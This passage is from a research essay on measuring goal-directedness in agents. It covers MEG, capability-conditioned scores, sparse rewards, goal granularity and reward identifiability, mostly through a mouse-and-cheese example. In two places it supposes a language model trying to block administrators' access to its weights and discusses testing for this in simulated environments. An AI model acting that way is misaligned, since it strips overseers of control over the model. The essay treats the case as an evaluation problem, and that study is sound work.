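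They have a point about the wording of the proposition, but the score does not depend on it. The proof uses the missing causal path only to show that all policies have the same expected utility. In the black hole example this is true by construction, so the score is zero by the definition of MEG. The formalisation would matter if the researcher chose a different target, such as which side the mouse passes on its way into the hole, but that would test a different hypothesis.

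### What a score of zero means

Rajcic and Søgaard draw two conclusions from these examples. The one in their main text is that the behavioural definition is too permissive, because it makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. That would be true of a test that counted every optimal policy as goal-directed, but not of MEG, which requires the goal to predict the agent's behaviour better than a random guess. A mouse that always turns left in an empty grid behaves optimally for the goal of getting cheese, but MEG still gives it a score of zero for that goal.

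Their other conclusion, in a footnote, is harder to answer. Zero is also the highest score any behaviour could get in these environments, so all behaviours come out as equally goal-directed. The mouse's MEG of zero therefore doesn't show that it isn't goal-directed.

MacDermott and colleagues largely agree. They describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. They are less careful in their informal summary of Proposition 3.3, where they say that a system can *never* be goal-directed towards a utility function it cannot affect. A mouse in a sealed box may want the cheese outside, and the proof shows only that we couldn't tell this from its movements.

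The evidence reading explains the examples well. Suppose an observer is 70% confident that the mouse wants cheese and then watches it wander around an empty grid. Its movements were equally likely whether or not it wants cheese, so the observer should still be 70% confident.

MEG is zero both in the empty grid and for a mouse that moves at random in the ordinary grid, but the observer can rule out a competent cheese-seeker only in the ordinary grid. There, a mouse that wanted cheese and had a β of 2 would go the right way 98% of the time. Any particular sequence of ten moves with five successes is therefore more than 500,000 times less probable for that mouse than for a random one.

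A simple fix is to report each score alongside the highest score that any policy could achieve in the same environment. The random mouse in the ordinary grid would then score 0 out of a possible 0.69, and the mouse in the empty grid would score 0 out of 0. Researchers would have to calculate this maximum for each environment, because MacDermott and colleagues' general upper limit depends only on the number of available actions and is still 0.69 in the empty grid.

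The better remedy is to change the environment. To find out whether the mouse likes cheese, we should put cheese in the grid. The same applies to Rajcic and Søgaard's language model that may be trying to block administrator access to its weights. If the model has no permission to change anything on the server, its failure to block access is no evidence about what it is trying to do, so a researcher would need a simulated server on which the relevant commands work. This supports Rajcic and Søgaard's view that problems of this type are technical and easy to fix, at least where someone can build the right environment.

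### Telling "does not want" from "cannot"

The three examples are extreme forms of a common problem. A mouse that often misses the cheese may not care about it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. If the mouse succeeds four times out of five, its MEG score is 0.19 in either case.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* addresses this by comparing what an agent achieves with what it could have achieved. Its measure, capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD), is

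$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{agent}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{best}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

The *R* terms are the average total rewards earned in the task by the agent, by random actions, and by the best policy within the agent's ability. A GD of 1 means the agent did as well as it could, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

The four-in-five mouse has an expected utility of 0.6, and the random mouse has 0. If the four-in-five mouse has a perfect nose, it could have reached 1, so its GD is 0.6 / 1 = 0.6. If its nose is wrong one time in five, 0.6 is the best it can do, so its GD is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

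The difficulty is finding out what the agent could have done. One study used tasks that break down into smaller ones, set in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In the simplest task, a language model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To do well, the model had to measure each block repeatedly and average the readings.

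To estimate a model's ability, the researchers tested measurement separately, asking the model for the height of one block and recording its error. They then simulated the full task 10,000 times. In each simulation, they added errors from the measuring test to the true heights, picked the two blocks that appeared tallest, and recorded the true height of a tower made from them. The average tower height is what the model should achieve if it measures as carefully during the full task as it did in the test. The random baseline comes from picking two blocks without regard to their height.

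For example, with four blocks, a tower of two random blocks averages 15 centimetres and a tower of the two tallest is 17. Suppose the simulation shows that a model measures the blocks well enough to build towers averaging 16.8 centimetres, but its actual towers average 16.2. Its GD is then (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

Three other tasks worked in a similar way. In the first, the researchers told the model the blocks' heights and asked it to divide them into two towers of nearly equal height, to test how hard it thinks. In the second, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared in the responses. The third combined all of this with measuring the blocks. For these tasks, the researchers also tested separately how many arrangements a model could list, how accurately it could evaluate them,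 whether it could pick the best one, and whether it could build what it had planned.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times at each block count (three, four and five). Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Most of the others fell clearly short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then continued without taking them.

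Goal-directedness (GD) did not always match success. No model built the two equal towers perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD on that task because they did about as well as their ability allowed. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building when that was all they had to do, but they were no better than the others at the full task, so their GD was lower.

Long conversations can make language models less accurate, so the researchers tested whether length explained the shortfall by leading the Gemini models through the measuring and building steps in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the task themselves, so length alone does not explain the shortfall. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter. This suggests that effort was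 part of the problem, although even the encouraged model remained well below its estimated ability. The models also ranked similarly across the four tasks, as one would expect if GD measures a lasting property of a model.

The method's main weakness is that it also estimates ability from behaviour. If a model is careless in the measuring test as well as in the full task, its estimated ability will be too low and its GD too high, possibly even perfect. The researchers assume that short tasks demand less motivation than long ones, which is plausible and fits their results, but they can't check it directly. A model might also score badly because it fails to see how the steps fit together, although the transcripts suggest that this was rare. GD covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model that has learned in training to finish quickly may cut its measurements short to pursue that goal instead.

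### Newer measurements

All eight models are now out of date, and the best were already so close to the maximum that these tasks leave little room to measure stronger models. Later studies have looked at related questions in other ways.

*Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026) shows how easily an estimate of ability can go wrong. Agents built on the DeepSeek and MiMo models tried to exploit software vulnerabilities in 41 tasks, periodically restarting from summaries of their progress. In some summaries, the agents judged a particular step impossible. The DeepSeek agent later achieved such a step in 10.6% of cases, compared with 21.8% in runs without that judgement, and the figures for MiMo were 13.7% and 28.7%. The judgements may have discouraged the agents, or the agents may have made them mostly in runs that were already going badly. Either way, in 61 cases the agents achieved a step they had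 judged impossible, so an observer who accepted those judgements would have underestimated their ability.

Arghal and colleagues varied the difficulty of their grids instead of estimating ability. The model's performance depended on a grid's size and clutter, but didn't drop when they transformed the grid without changing its difficulty. This points to limited ability, because an agent that didn't care about reaching the goal square would have no reason to do better on easy grids.

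*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids part of the problem by offering models a choice. The researchers gave the model 1,500 pairs of tasks, let it pick and do one from each pair, then rated the effort in each answer and measured its length. A choice can reveal a preference even when the model is bad at both tasks, though a model may also choose whichever task it finds easier.

A single average can also hide changes over time. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) gave agents an explicit goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift tended to increase as the models became more likely to copy patterns from earlier in the text. An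 agent that drifts might therefore start a task with both the ability and the goal and still fail later.

### Why GD does not solve the three cases

Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that GD could, in theory, deal with the stone and the black hole, because the best achievable behaviour would be severely limited by the agent's lack of ability. The formula gives a different result. In the empty grid, the agent's policy, the random policy and the best policy within its ability all have an expected utility of −1, so

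$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{-1 - (-1)}{-1 - (-1)} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. The stone gives the same fraction, and so does the black hole, with +1 in place of −1. GD can correct for limited ability only if the agent can still achieve something better than chance.

An undefined result has one advantage over MEG's zero, since nobody could mistake it for a finding that the mouse doesn't want cheese. The two measures also behave differently as an environment approaches the empty grid. Suppose that only 1% of grids contain cheese, and that the four-in-five mouse can always smell where the cheese is, if there is any. Its GD is still 0.6, because the numerator and the denominator shrink together, while its MEG falls from 0.19 to 0.0019. GD describes how much of its ability the mouse uses when there is cheese, and MEG describes how little we learn from an average run. A researcher with 100 runs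 should pay attention to MEG, because any estimate of GD would depend on about one run in which the mouse's choice mattered.

### Allowing only sparse goals

Changing the environment does not help when someone has tailored the goal to the behaviour. To address this, Xu and Rivera propose considering only *sparse* reward functions, which give little or no reward except in a few situations. Their classifier-based test can compare near-optimal policies for sparse rewards with random policies, or with near-optimal policies for *dense* rewards, which assign a value everywhere.

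In Xu and Rivera's ten-state environments, a reward function that rewards the agent for whatever it does needs an entry for each state, so allowing only one or two entries rules it out. A sparse reward can still predict behaviour in all ten states, because from each of them some action leads most quickly to the rewarded state. The constant reward function is also harmless. Every policy is optimal for it, so choosing one of its optimal policies at random is the same as choosing any policy at random, which is the baseline. Xu and Rivera also assume near-optimal planning, which excludes the cheese-hater that gets everything backwards.

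The experiments give this idea only limited support. In the small environments, classifiers could distinguish policies built from sparse rewards from random policies, but with the features available they could not reliably distinguish them from policies built from dense rewards. The result also depended on the environments having a regular structure, in which the agent could always choose to stay put. When Xu and Rivera made the effects of actions random and computed the best policy for each of 10,000 reward functions, even the most common policy appeared no more than three times. Sparser rewards made no difference. In such an environment, almost all policies are about equally likely to be optimal for some goal, so we learn almost nothing from finding that a particular policy is.

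For a simulated taxi with 500 states, Xu and Rivera trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, which covered about 1% of the states, and 50 on dense ones. Their classifiers separated the two sets well. But the classifiers rated policies trained on the game's normal reward as strongly dense, even though that reward is fairly sparse and is positive only when the taxi delivers the passenger. Xu and Rivera suspect the rating was dense because the taxi can earn the positive reward only once, whereas their training policies could return to a rewarded state repeatedly. When they trained the classifiers on sparse rewards that covered 10% of the states instead of 1%, the ratings of all the test policies moved towards sparse. The result therefore depends partly on what the researcher counts as sparse.

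They also tried an analogy with language models, training Meta's LLaMA-2-7B further on maths problems and correcting it either on every token or on only one or ten random tokens per text. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the resulting models by their internal activations, so this was no longer a purely behavioural test. On models trained with a different set of maths problems, the classifier ranked the three kinds correctly and identified the densely trained ones with more than 70% accuracy. It also classified a model trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method that gives one correction per text, as sparse with about 66% accuracy. These results show that the amount of feedback in training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the sparsely trained models were pursuing goals, since all the models were learning to reproduce the same kind of text.

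Requiring goals to be sparse also excludes some that an agent could really have. Staying warm is a natural goal for a mouse, but its reward function is dense because it depends on the temperature of every square. Whether a goal is sparse also depends on how we describe the world. In the mouse's diagram, getting the cheese is a single outcome. If we described the grid in enough detail to record the position of every crumb, the same goal would cover a vast number of states.

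## How finely does the goal have to be described?

A mouse that follows a smell to a piece of cheddar may want food, cheese, cheddar or that one piece. These descriptions of its goal differ in *granularity*, or level of detail. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that it is very hard in general to tell such goals apart unless someone has first defined them precisely.

They argue mostly through questions. If we replaced the cheese with a new piece, would the mouse run after that one? Would it still go for the cheese if it could only eat it later? If we separated the proteins from the rest of the cheese, which part would the mouse choose? Does it eat to relieve its hunger, or to stop anyone else from eating the cheese? We could ask similar questions about a tennis player, who may want just to win a match, or to win it by a certain margin or within a certain time.

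In the general version of the objection, a goal is a list of propositions that must all be true for the goal to be met. The problem is how to tell from behaviour whether an agent pursues G = {p₁, …, pₙ} or the narrower goal G′ = {p₁, …, pₙ₊₁}. If G is "the mouse has cheese", the added proposition might be "the cheese is cheddar".

We can work out when two such goals predict the same behaviour. Suppose each goal has a utility of 1 when all its propositions are true and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of an action *d*, given what the mouse observes *s*, is then the probability that all the propositions come true, so

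$$\mathbb{E}[U_{G'} \mid d, s] = P(p_{n+1} \mid G, d, s)\;\mathbb{E}[U_G \mid d, s]$$

If the first factor on the right is the same positive number for every action and observation, the narrower goal is the broader one on a different scale. MEG doesn't depend on scale, so the two goals get the same score whatever the mouse does. In a grid where all cheese is cheddar, the factor is 1. If only a tenth of the cheese is cheddar, but the mouse can neither tell nor influence which pieces are cheddar, the factor is 0.1 and the scores still match. We can separate the two goals only in situations where the mouse can choose between kinds of cheese, or at least tell which kind is there.

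### Cheddar and gouda

Suppose one side of the grid has cheddar and the other has nothing in half the runs, and the mouse goes to the cheddar 80% of the time. In the other half, one side has cheddar and the other has gouda, and the mouse chooses each equally often. Each hypothesis about the mouse's goal assigns +1 to outcomes that satisfy that goal and −1 to all others.

If the goal is "any cheese" and the alternative to cheddar is nothing, the calculation is the same as for the original four-in-five mouse, with a best β of log 2 and a gain over guessing of 0.193 nats. If the alternative is gouda, both moves are worth +1, so the prediction is a coin flip for every β and the gain is 0. The average gain across the two cases is 0.096 nats.

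Under the "cheddar" hypothesis, the two kinds of run look alike, because in both there is cheddar on one side and something worthless on the other. With a single β for both, the hypothesis must predict the same chance of choosing cheddar in each. The mouse chooses it 80% of the time in one and 50% in the other, or 65% overall, so the best prediction is 65% (a β of about 0.31). The score is

$$0.65 \log 0.65 + 0.35 \log 0.35 + \log 2 = 0.046$$

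| Hypothesis | Gain with cheddar or nothing | Gain with cheddar or gouda | MEG (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any cheese | 0.193 | 0 | 0.096 |
| Cheddar | 0.139 | −0.047 | 0.046 |

The "cheddar" hypothesis does worse than a coin flip when gouda is available. It would tie at 0.096 if we allowed a separate β for each kind of run, since we could then set β to 0 whenever gouda was present. But that would mean the mouse wants cheddar and stops caring about it when gouda is around. MEG excludes this explanation by using one β for the whole policy.

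The hypotheses differ by 0.05 nats per run, so it typically takes about 60 runs for "any cheese" to become 20 times as probable as "cheddar". A better experiment would replace the choice with runs in which gouda is the only cheese. If the mouse takes gouda over nothing 80% of the time, "any cheese" scores 0.193 and "cheddar" scores 0.096, and about 30 runs are enough.

Neither experiment shows that the mouse wants cheese as such. "Food", "dairy products" and "cheddar or gouda but no other cheese" all predict the same behaviour in these runs. We could put bread in the grid to test the first, butter to test the second and brie to test the third. The mouse would also choose evenly between cheddar and gouda if it couldn't smell the difference. Experiments can rule out particular alternatives but never all of them, because someone could always propose another. This limit applies to any hypothesis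 we test by experiment, including those about things without goals.

Some finer distinctions are also only differences of wording. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) compare goals to sentences, which can differ in form but mean the same thing. For example, wanting to eat out less is roughly the same goal as wanting to cook at home more, although the second may be easier to plan for, because thinking of one dish to cook is easier than thinking of all the restaurants to avoid. In their account of reinforcement learning, the meaning of a reward function is its ranking of policies. If two descriptions of the mouse's goal rank every policy in the same order, no behaviour can distinguish them, but the choice between them also makes no difference to predictions.

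### A narrower goal can fit better than the true one

When MEG has to search for an unknown goal instead of using candidates the researcher has chosen, the search can favour a narrower goal than the agent has. MacDermott and colleagues show this in CliffWorld, the windy grid with a cliff along the top row. They extended the goal from one square to up to four, along the top row and the last column, and measured the optimal policy for each version.

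| Goal squares | MEG for the true reward | MEG for an unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Each of the four policies is perfect for its own goal, yet the score for the true reward falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three. MacDermott and colleagues explain that more policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of aiming for it. The score rises slightly at four squares, which doesn't fit this explanation, and they don't comment on it.

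The score for an unknown goal stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts the agent's path better than the reward used to compute its policy does. With four squares, that utility function scores almost twice as high as the original reward.

The same thing can happen to the mouse with three exits, two of which lead to cheese. If it always uses the nearer of the two, "cheese" scores 0.41 nats, while "cheese from the nearer exit" scores the maximum of 1.10. The narrower goal predicts this behaviour better, so the score is correct as a measure of fit. But it is misleading if we use it to predict what the mouse will do when we block the nearer exit. A mouse that wants cheese will go to the other exit that leads to cheese, while a mouse that only wants cheese from the nearer exit has no reason to.

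### Means score at least as high as ends

The question of whether the mouse wants cheese or relief from hunger exposes a different bias. MacDermott and colleagues prove a theorem about what they call *pseudo-terminal goals*. Let T be a target that the agent's decisions D affect only through some intermediate variables M, so that once we know M, the decisions tell us nothing more about T. Then

$$\mathrm{MEG}_T(D) \le \mathrm{MEG}_M(D)$$

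where each side is the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves.

To prove it, take any utility function over T and give each value of M the average utility of the outcomes it leads to:

$$U_M(m) = \sum_t P(T = t \mid M = m)\; U_T(t)$$

Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction that follows from a goal about T also follows from some goal about M. The best score for M must therefore be at least as high as the best score for T.

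For the mouse, M is whether it gets the cheese and T is whether its hunger goes away. If nothing else in the grid relieves hunger, the cheese hypothesis always scores at least as high as the hunger hypothesis, even for a mouse that cares only about its hunger. MacDermott and colleagues present this as an advantage, because we don't have to follow an agent far into the future to find evidence of its goals. Under the theorem's condition, an agent that is goal-directed towards next week's outcomes will also appear goal-directed towards tomorrow's. But for the same reason, we can't tell from the score whether an outcome is the agent's final goal or only a step towards it.

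The theorem's condition fails if we feed the mouse before half the runs. How full it is then affects both its decision and its hunger at the end, so knowing whether it got the cheese no longer screens off the decision from the final hunger. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time when hungry and moves at random when full. "Relief from hunger" predicts both behaviours, since a full mouse has no hunger to relieve, and it scores 0.096. "Cheese" scores only 0.046, because a single β has to cover both cases and can match only the overall rate of 65%. The arithmetic is the same as for cheddar and gouda, and the more distant goal now scores higher.

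Psychologists have long used experiments of this kind, which they call *reward devaluation*. Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that has learned to find water in a maze. If the experimenter moves the water and the rat soon stops going to the old place, psychologists take this as evidence of a goal, and if it keeps going there, as evidence of a habit.

### The choice of variables

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG may also depend on whether the researcher uses a binary variable or a more detailed one. For targets, their theorem implies that the best score for the detailed variable can't be lower than the best score for the binary one, because knowing which cheese the mouse got also tells us whether it got any. Suppose a mouse goes to cheddar 80% of the time, whether the alternative is gouda or nothing. If we record only whether it gets cheese, its score is 0.096, because when the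 alternative is gouda it gets cheese whichever it chooses. If we record the kind of cheese, its score is 0.193.

The description of the actions matters too, because it changes what counts as random. Suppose the grid has one opening on the left and three on the right, and the three on the right all lead to the same place. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69 if we record only the side it chooses. If we record the opening instead, a random mouse would go right three times out of four, so finding cheese on the left scores higher (log 4) than finding it on the right (log 4 − log 3). The average rises to 0.84, even though the mouse behaves the same way.

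### Environments that pull goals apart

Rajcic and Søgaard's questions mostly ask what the mouse *would* do, and many describe an experiment someone could run. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies how much such experiments can reveal. In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. Only *x* may be rewarding, or there may be a smaller reward at another square *y*, which the agent passes through when *y* is on the way. A second maze with different walls shows that *y* is rewarding. A third shows that the agent prefers *y* when *y* is at most 4 steps away and *x* is at least 11 steps away.

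They call this ambiguity *experimental* because more experiments can remove it. *Representational* ambiguity remains in every environment. It includes the arbitrary scale of the rewards, which they regard as no more important than whether we count money in dollars or cents. It also includes the possibility that the agent is indifferent to everything, which fits any behaviour.

If the experimenter can build any environment from a fixed set of *d* states, a short procedure removes all the experimental ambiguity:

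1. Put the states in pairs and let the agent either stay in one or move to the other. Each environment can test all the pairs at once, which halves the number of candidates for the best state. Find the worst state in the same way.
2. For each remaining state, let the agent choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. Adjust the odds until it has no preference.

If the mouse is indifferent between gouda for certain and a 70% chance of cheddar with a 30% chance of nothing, gouda is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 (nothing) to 1 (cheddar). The number of environments needed grows only with log(*d*/ε), where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error we will accept. For 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 20 environments are enough.

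Real experimenters have less freedom, so Amin and Singh also tested a version in which they could only add walls to a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best method they tried gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for some square. After 25 mazes, each chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error was 0.27 on average. When the mazes were chosen at random, it was at least 0.97.

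These results require an agent that acts optimally in every maze and has the same reward function throughout. The four-in-five mouse breaks the first assumption, and one of its wrong turns could permanently eliminate the true goal. More recent work allows for mistakes by assuming soft-optimal agents, as MEG does. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an exact condition for when behaviour in two environments reveals the reward function, up to a constant:

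$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2n-1$$

*n* is the number of states, the matrix *T*ⁱₐ gives the probabilities of moving between states in environment *i* after action *a*, and γ is the weight the agent gives to reward one step later. In a single environment, we can choose any long-run value for each state and still find a reward function that explains the behaviour, so there are *n* unknowns. A second environment adds *n* more, but the reward for each action in each state must be the same in both, which gives equations relating the unknowns. The condition holds when these equations determine all the unknowns up to one constant.

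The condition can never hold, in any number of environments, if the state includes something that changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the weather does. A mouse that enjoys sunshine as well as cheese behaves just like one that only wants cheese, because it can't make the sun come out. Missing its taste for sunshine doesn't affect our predictions until the mouse can move into the sun.

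Which environments we choose can matter more than how many. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. An agent taught in the first learns a reward function that works in both, while teaching in the second leaves an ambiguity that can cause failures in the first. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) present a method that chooses environments automatically. It goes through the available environments in turn to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the one that should add the most information where the estimate is weakest. It needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn a reward function that transferred equally well.

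The same approach can work for AI systems, as with the useless keys that Arghal and colleagues put in their grids. If we suspect a language model of trying to block administrator access to its weights, we might test whether it tries to block all access or only access that allows changes. We could simulate an administrator who can read the weights but not alter them, and see whether the model still tries to block access.

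However, none of these methods finds the right granularity by itself. Amin and Singh start from a fixed list of states, and Villin and colleagues start from a known list of features that the reward depends on. If the list includes cheese but not kinds of cheese, no sequence of mazes will reveal that the agent prefers cheddar. Researchers can use these experiments to find which goal fits best at a given level of description, but they still have to choose the level themselves.

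### Is the choice arbitrary?

One response is to state that choice as part of the result. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can only measure a system's agency relative to a *reference frame*, a set of choices the observer makes beforehand. They define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and divide it into four properties that each depend on such a choice.

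The first is *individuality*, which requires a boundary between the agent and its surroundings. In an example borrowed from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick that we could count as part of either the person or the environment. For an AI system, we could draw the boundary to include or exclude the random number generator, and this choice can change quantities such as the optimal policy.

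An agent must also be the source of its own actions, like a bird flapping its wings and unlike a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. Whether a causal model classes something as an agent in this sense depends on which variables the model contains, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge about their own definition. MacDermott and colleagues add that the Kenton algorithm finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, although both diagrams describe essentially the same causal relationships.

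*Normativity* is having a goal. As with Dennett's lectern, an observer can invent a goal for anything, such as saying that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock, so we need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless. The last property, *adaptivity*, is responding to inputs. The mouse that follows the smell is adaptive in this sense because it goes left for one smell and right for another. It is not adaptive if we require it to change its rule, since it always responds to the same smell in the same way.

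Abel and colleagues repeatedly call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that the choices are necessary. A train's speed is also relative to a reference frame, but it is still a fact that the train is moving at 100 kilometres per hour relative to the ground. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) similarly defends its relative definition of an agent, arguing that such choices are part of specifying what is being studied and that comparisons are meaningful as long as the choices match. In the grid with cheddar and gouda, anyone who uses the same variables, runs and formula will find that "any cheese" beats "cheddar" by 0.05 nats. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that this number describes how well a model fits a system, but the fit is a matter of fact, as Dennett said of the intentional stance.

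The comparison with speed is less reassuring because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues have no such rule and say they still lack a mathematical definition of a frame. The theorem about pseudo-terminal goals helps a little, because it guarantees that a more detailed target never lowers the best score.

Some frames are better than others. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose one, but they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion, based on Dennett's intentional stance. This suggests using the coarsest description of a goal that predicts behaviour as well as finer ones do. Abel and Ho give the example of a driver whose mental map leaves out bike paths because the paths would never change the route. Researchers who study *causal abstraction* similarly require a simplified causal model to predict the same effects as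 the detailed model for the interventions of interest.

When the mouse picks evenly between cheddar and gouda, giving the two cheeses different utilities can't improve on 0.096, so by this rule "cheese" is detailed enough. When it chooses cheddar over gouda 80% of the time, the extra detail adds 0.096 nats per run. If the detail takes ten bits to write down, Orseau and colleagues' weighting, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each bit, penalises it by 6.9 nats. The finer description then overtakes the coarser one after about 72 runs.

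The observer still has to decide how to count the bits and which situations the description has to cover. In a grid that only ever contains cheddar, adding detail to "the mouse wants cheese" would not improve predictions. The same description may be too coarse for a cheese shop, and a researcher who wants to predict the mouse's behaviour there has to test the mouse on more than cheddar.

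## What if we are unsure what the goal covers or what the agent believes?

Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether a mouse that wants cheese would accept cream cheese, and whether giving it the legal rights to some cheese would satisfy its goal. Both questions are about what the goal covers, and we can answer the first by offering the mouse some cream cheese. We may also be unsure what the mouse believes. Mistaken beliefs are harder to deal with, because they can make a mouse that wants cheese behave just like one that avoids it.

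### Would cream cheese do?

To state the objection generally, Rajcic and Søgaard replace one of the propositions that make up a goal with another that it entails or resembles, and ask how we could tell which of the two goals the agent has. If one proposition entails the other, as "the mouse has cheddar" entails "the mouse has cheese", the goals are nested and the experiments with cheddar and gouda apply. If the propositions only resemble each other, neither goal has to include the other. For example, a mouse that likes soft white food would take cream cheese and yoghurt but leave the cheddar.

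If we are unsure what the goal covers or what the agent believes, we can assign probabilities to the possibilities and update them as we observe the agent's behaviour. Suppose that, given a choice between something it wants and nothing, the mouse chooses what it wants 80% of the time, and we think there is a 50% chance that its goal includes cream cheese. If we offer it cream cheese or nothing, it should choose the cream cheese 80% of the time if its goal includes it and 50% of the time if not. If it chooses the cream cheese in eight runs out of ten, the probability that its goal includes cream cheese rises from 50% to 87%.

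An experiment can also separate legal ownership of the cheese from possession. Suppose the mouse becomes the legal owner on every run, wherever it goes. A mouse that only wants ownership then has no reason to prefer either side, so this hypothesis scores 0 on MEG. The hypothesis that it wants the cheese itself still scores 0.19 for a mouse that goes to the cheese four times in five. The distinction matters more for a language model that may be trying to block administrator access to its weights. A company policy that forbids administrators to log in might serve that goal as well as a changed password, and a researcher who only watched for changed passwords would miss this.

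Rajcic and Søgaard add that such ambiguities compound in real life. A goal with ten unclear terms, each with two possible meanings, has 1,024 versions. Ten experiments could identify the right version if each settled the meaning of one term, but real behaviour is noisy and the terms may interact, as they do for a mouse that wants cheese only together with olives. There may also be no right version to find, since a mouse that has never tasted cream cheese may have no preference about it yet, and its first taste could create one.

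The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that the mouse's goal is "cheese", which is too vague. It is much weaker against a test that assigns a utility to each outcome in the experiment, because that test doesn't depend on what the word "cheese" covers.

### One move, several explanations

Suppose we know exactly what counts as cheese, but think the mouse is equally likely to want it or to want to avoid it. The mouse does what it believes will serve its goal 80% of the time, and we see it move right. If we know that it believed the cheese was on the right, the probability that it wants cheese rises from 50% to 80%.

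Now suppose we aren't sure what it believed. Let *q* be the probability we assign to its having believed that the cheese was on the right, as opposed to the left. A mouse that wants cheese goes right with probability 0.8 if it believed this and 0.2 if it didn't. For a mouse that avoids cheese, the two numbers swap. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(\text{wants cheese} \mid \text{right}) = 0.8q + 0.2(1-q) = 0.2 + 0.6q$$

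If *q* is 0.2, the probability that the mouse wants cheese falls from 0.5 to 0.32. If *q* is 0.5, that probability stays at 0.5, and we learn nothing about the goal from the move. The table shows how the move changes the probability of each combination of goal and belief when *q* is 0.2.

| Goal | Belief about the cheese | Before the move | After it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants it | On the right | 0.10 | 0.16 |
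| Wants it | On the left | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Avoids it | On the right | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Avoids it | On the left | 0.40 | 0.64 |

After the move, the probability that the mouse believed the cheese was on the right is still 0.2, but the probability of the goal now depends on that belief. If we later learn that the mouse did believe this, the probability that it wants cheese rises from 0.32 to 0.8.

The case is different if the mouse itself is unsure where the cheese is. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the cheese is on the right, a mouse that wants cheese will aim left and go right only by mistake. Seeing it go right then lowers the probability that it wants cheese to 0.2 instead of 0.32.

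Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem if the mouse has the same belief throughout. Suppose we are 95% sure that the mouse knows where the cheese is, with a 5% chance that it reads the smell backwards. As it keeps following the smell 80% of the time, the probability that it wants cheese approaches 0.95, because we can't become more confident about its goal than we are about its beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's backwards cheese-hater raised a similar difficulty, but beliefs are easier to change than planning. For example, we could put the cheese behind glass so that the mouse can see it.

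### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An agent may be right about everything it has met and still have beliefs we can't work out from its behaviour. Suppose a lamp always lights up on the side where the cheese is. One mouse believes the lamp makes the cheese appear, and another believes whoever puts out the cheese also switches on the lamp. Both want cheese and both go to the light. If they then see an experimenter switch on the right lamp by hand, the first mouse will go right, while the second has no reason to.

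Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much we can predict in such cases. They represent the agent's world model as a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that determine each variable from its causes, some of which we can't observe. We can use such a model to calculate what would happen if someone forced a variable to take a particular value. They claim only that an AI system acts as if it used these equations, not that it literally contains them. A belief is any probability that follows from the model, and the agent always takes the action that is best according to its model.

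They also assume that the agent is *grounded*, meaning that its beliefs about the effects of every decision are correct in the environment where we observe it. The observer sees the agent's decisions, the circumstances of each decision and the resulting utility, and has data on every possible decision. The observer therefore knows the agent's goal but not how the agent thinks the world works.

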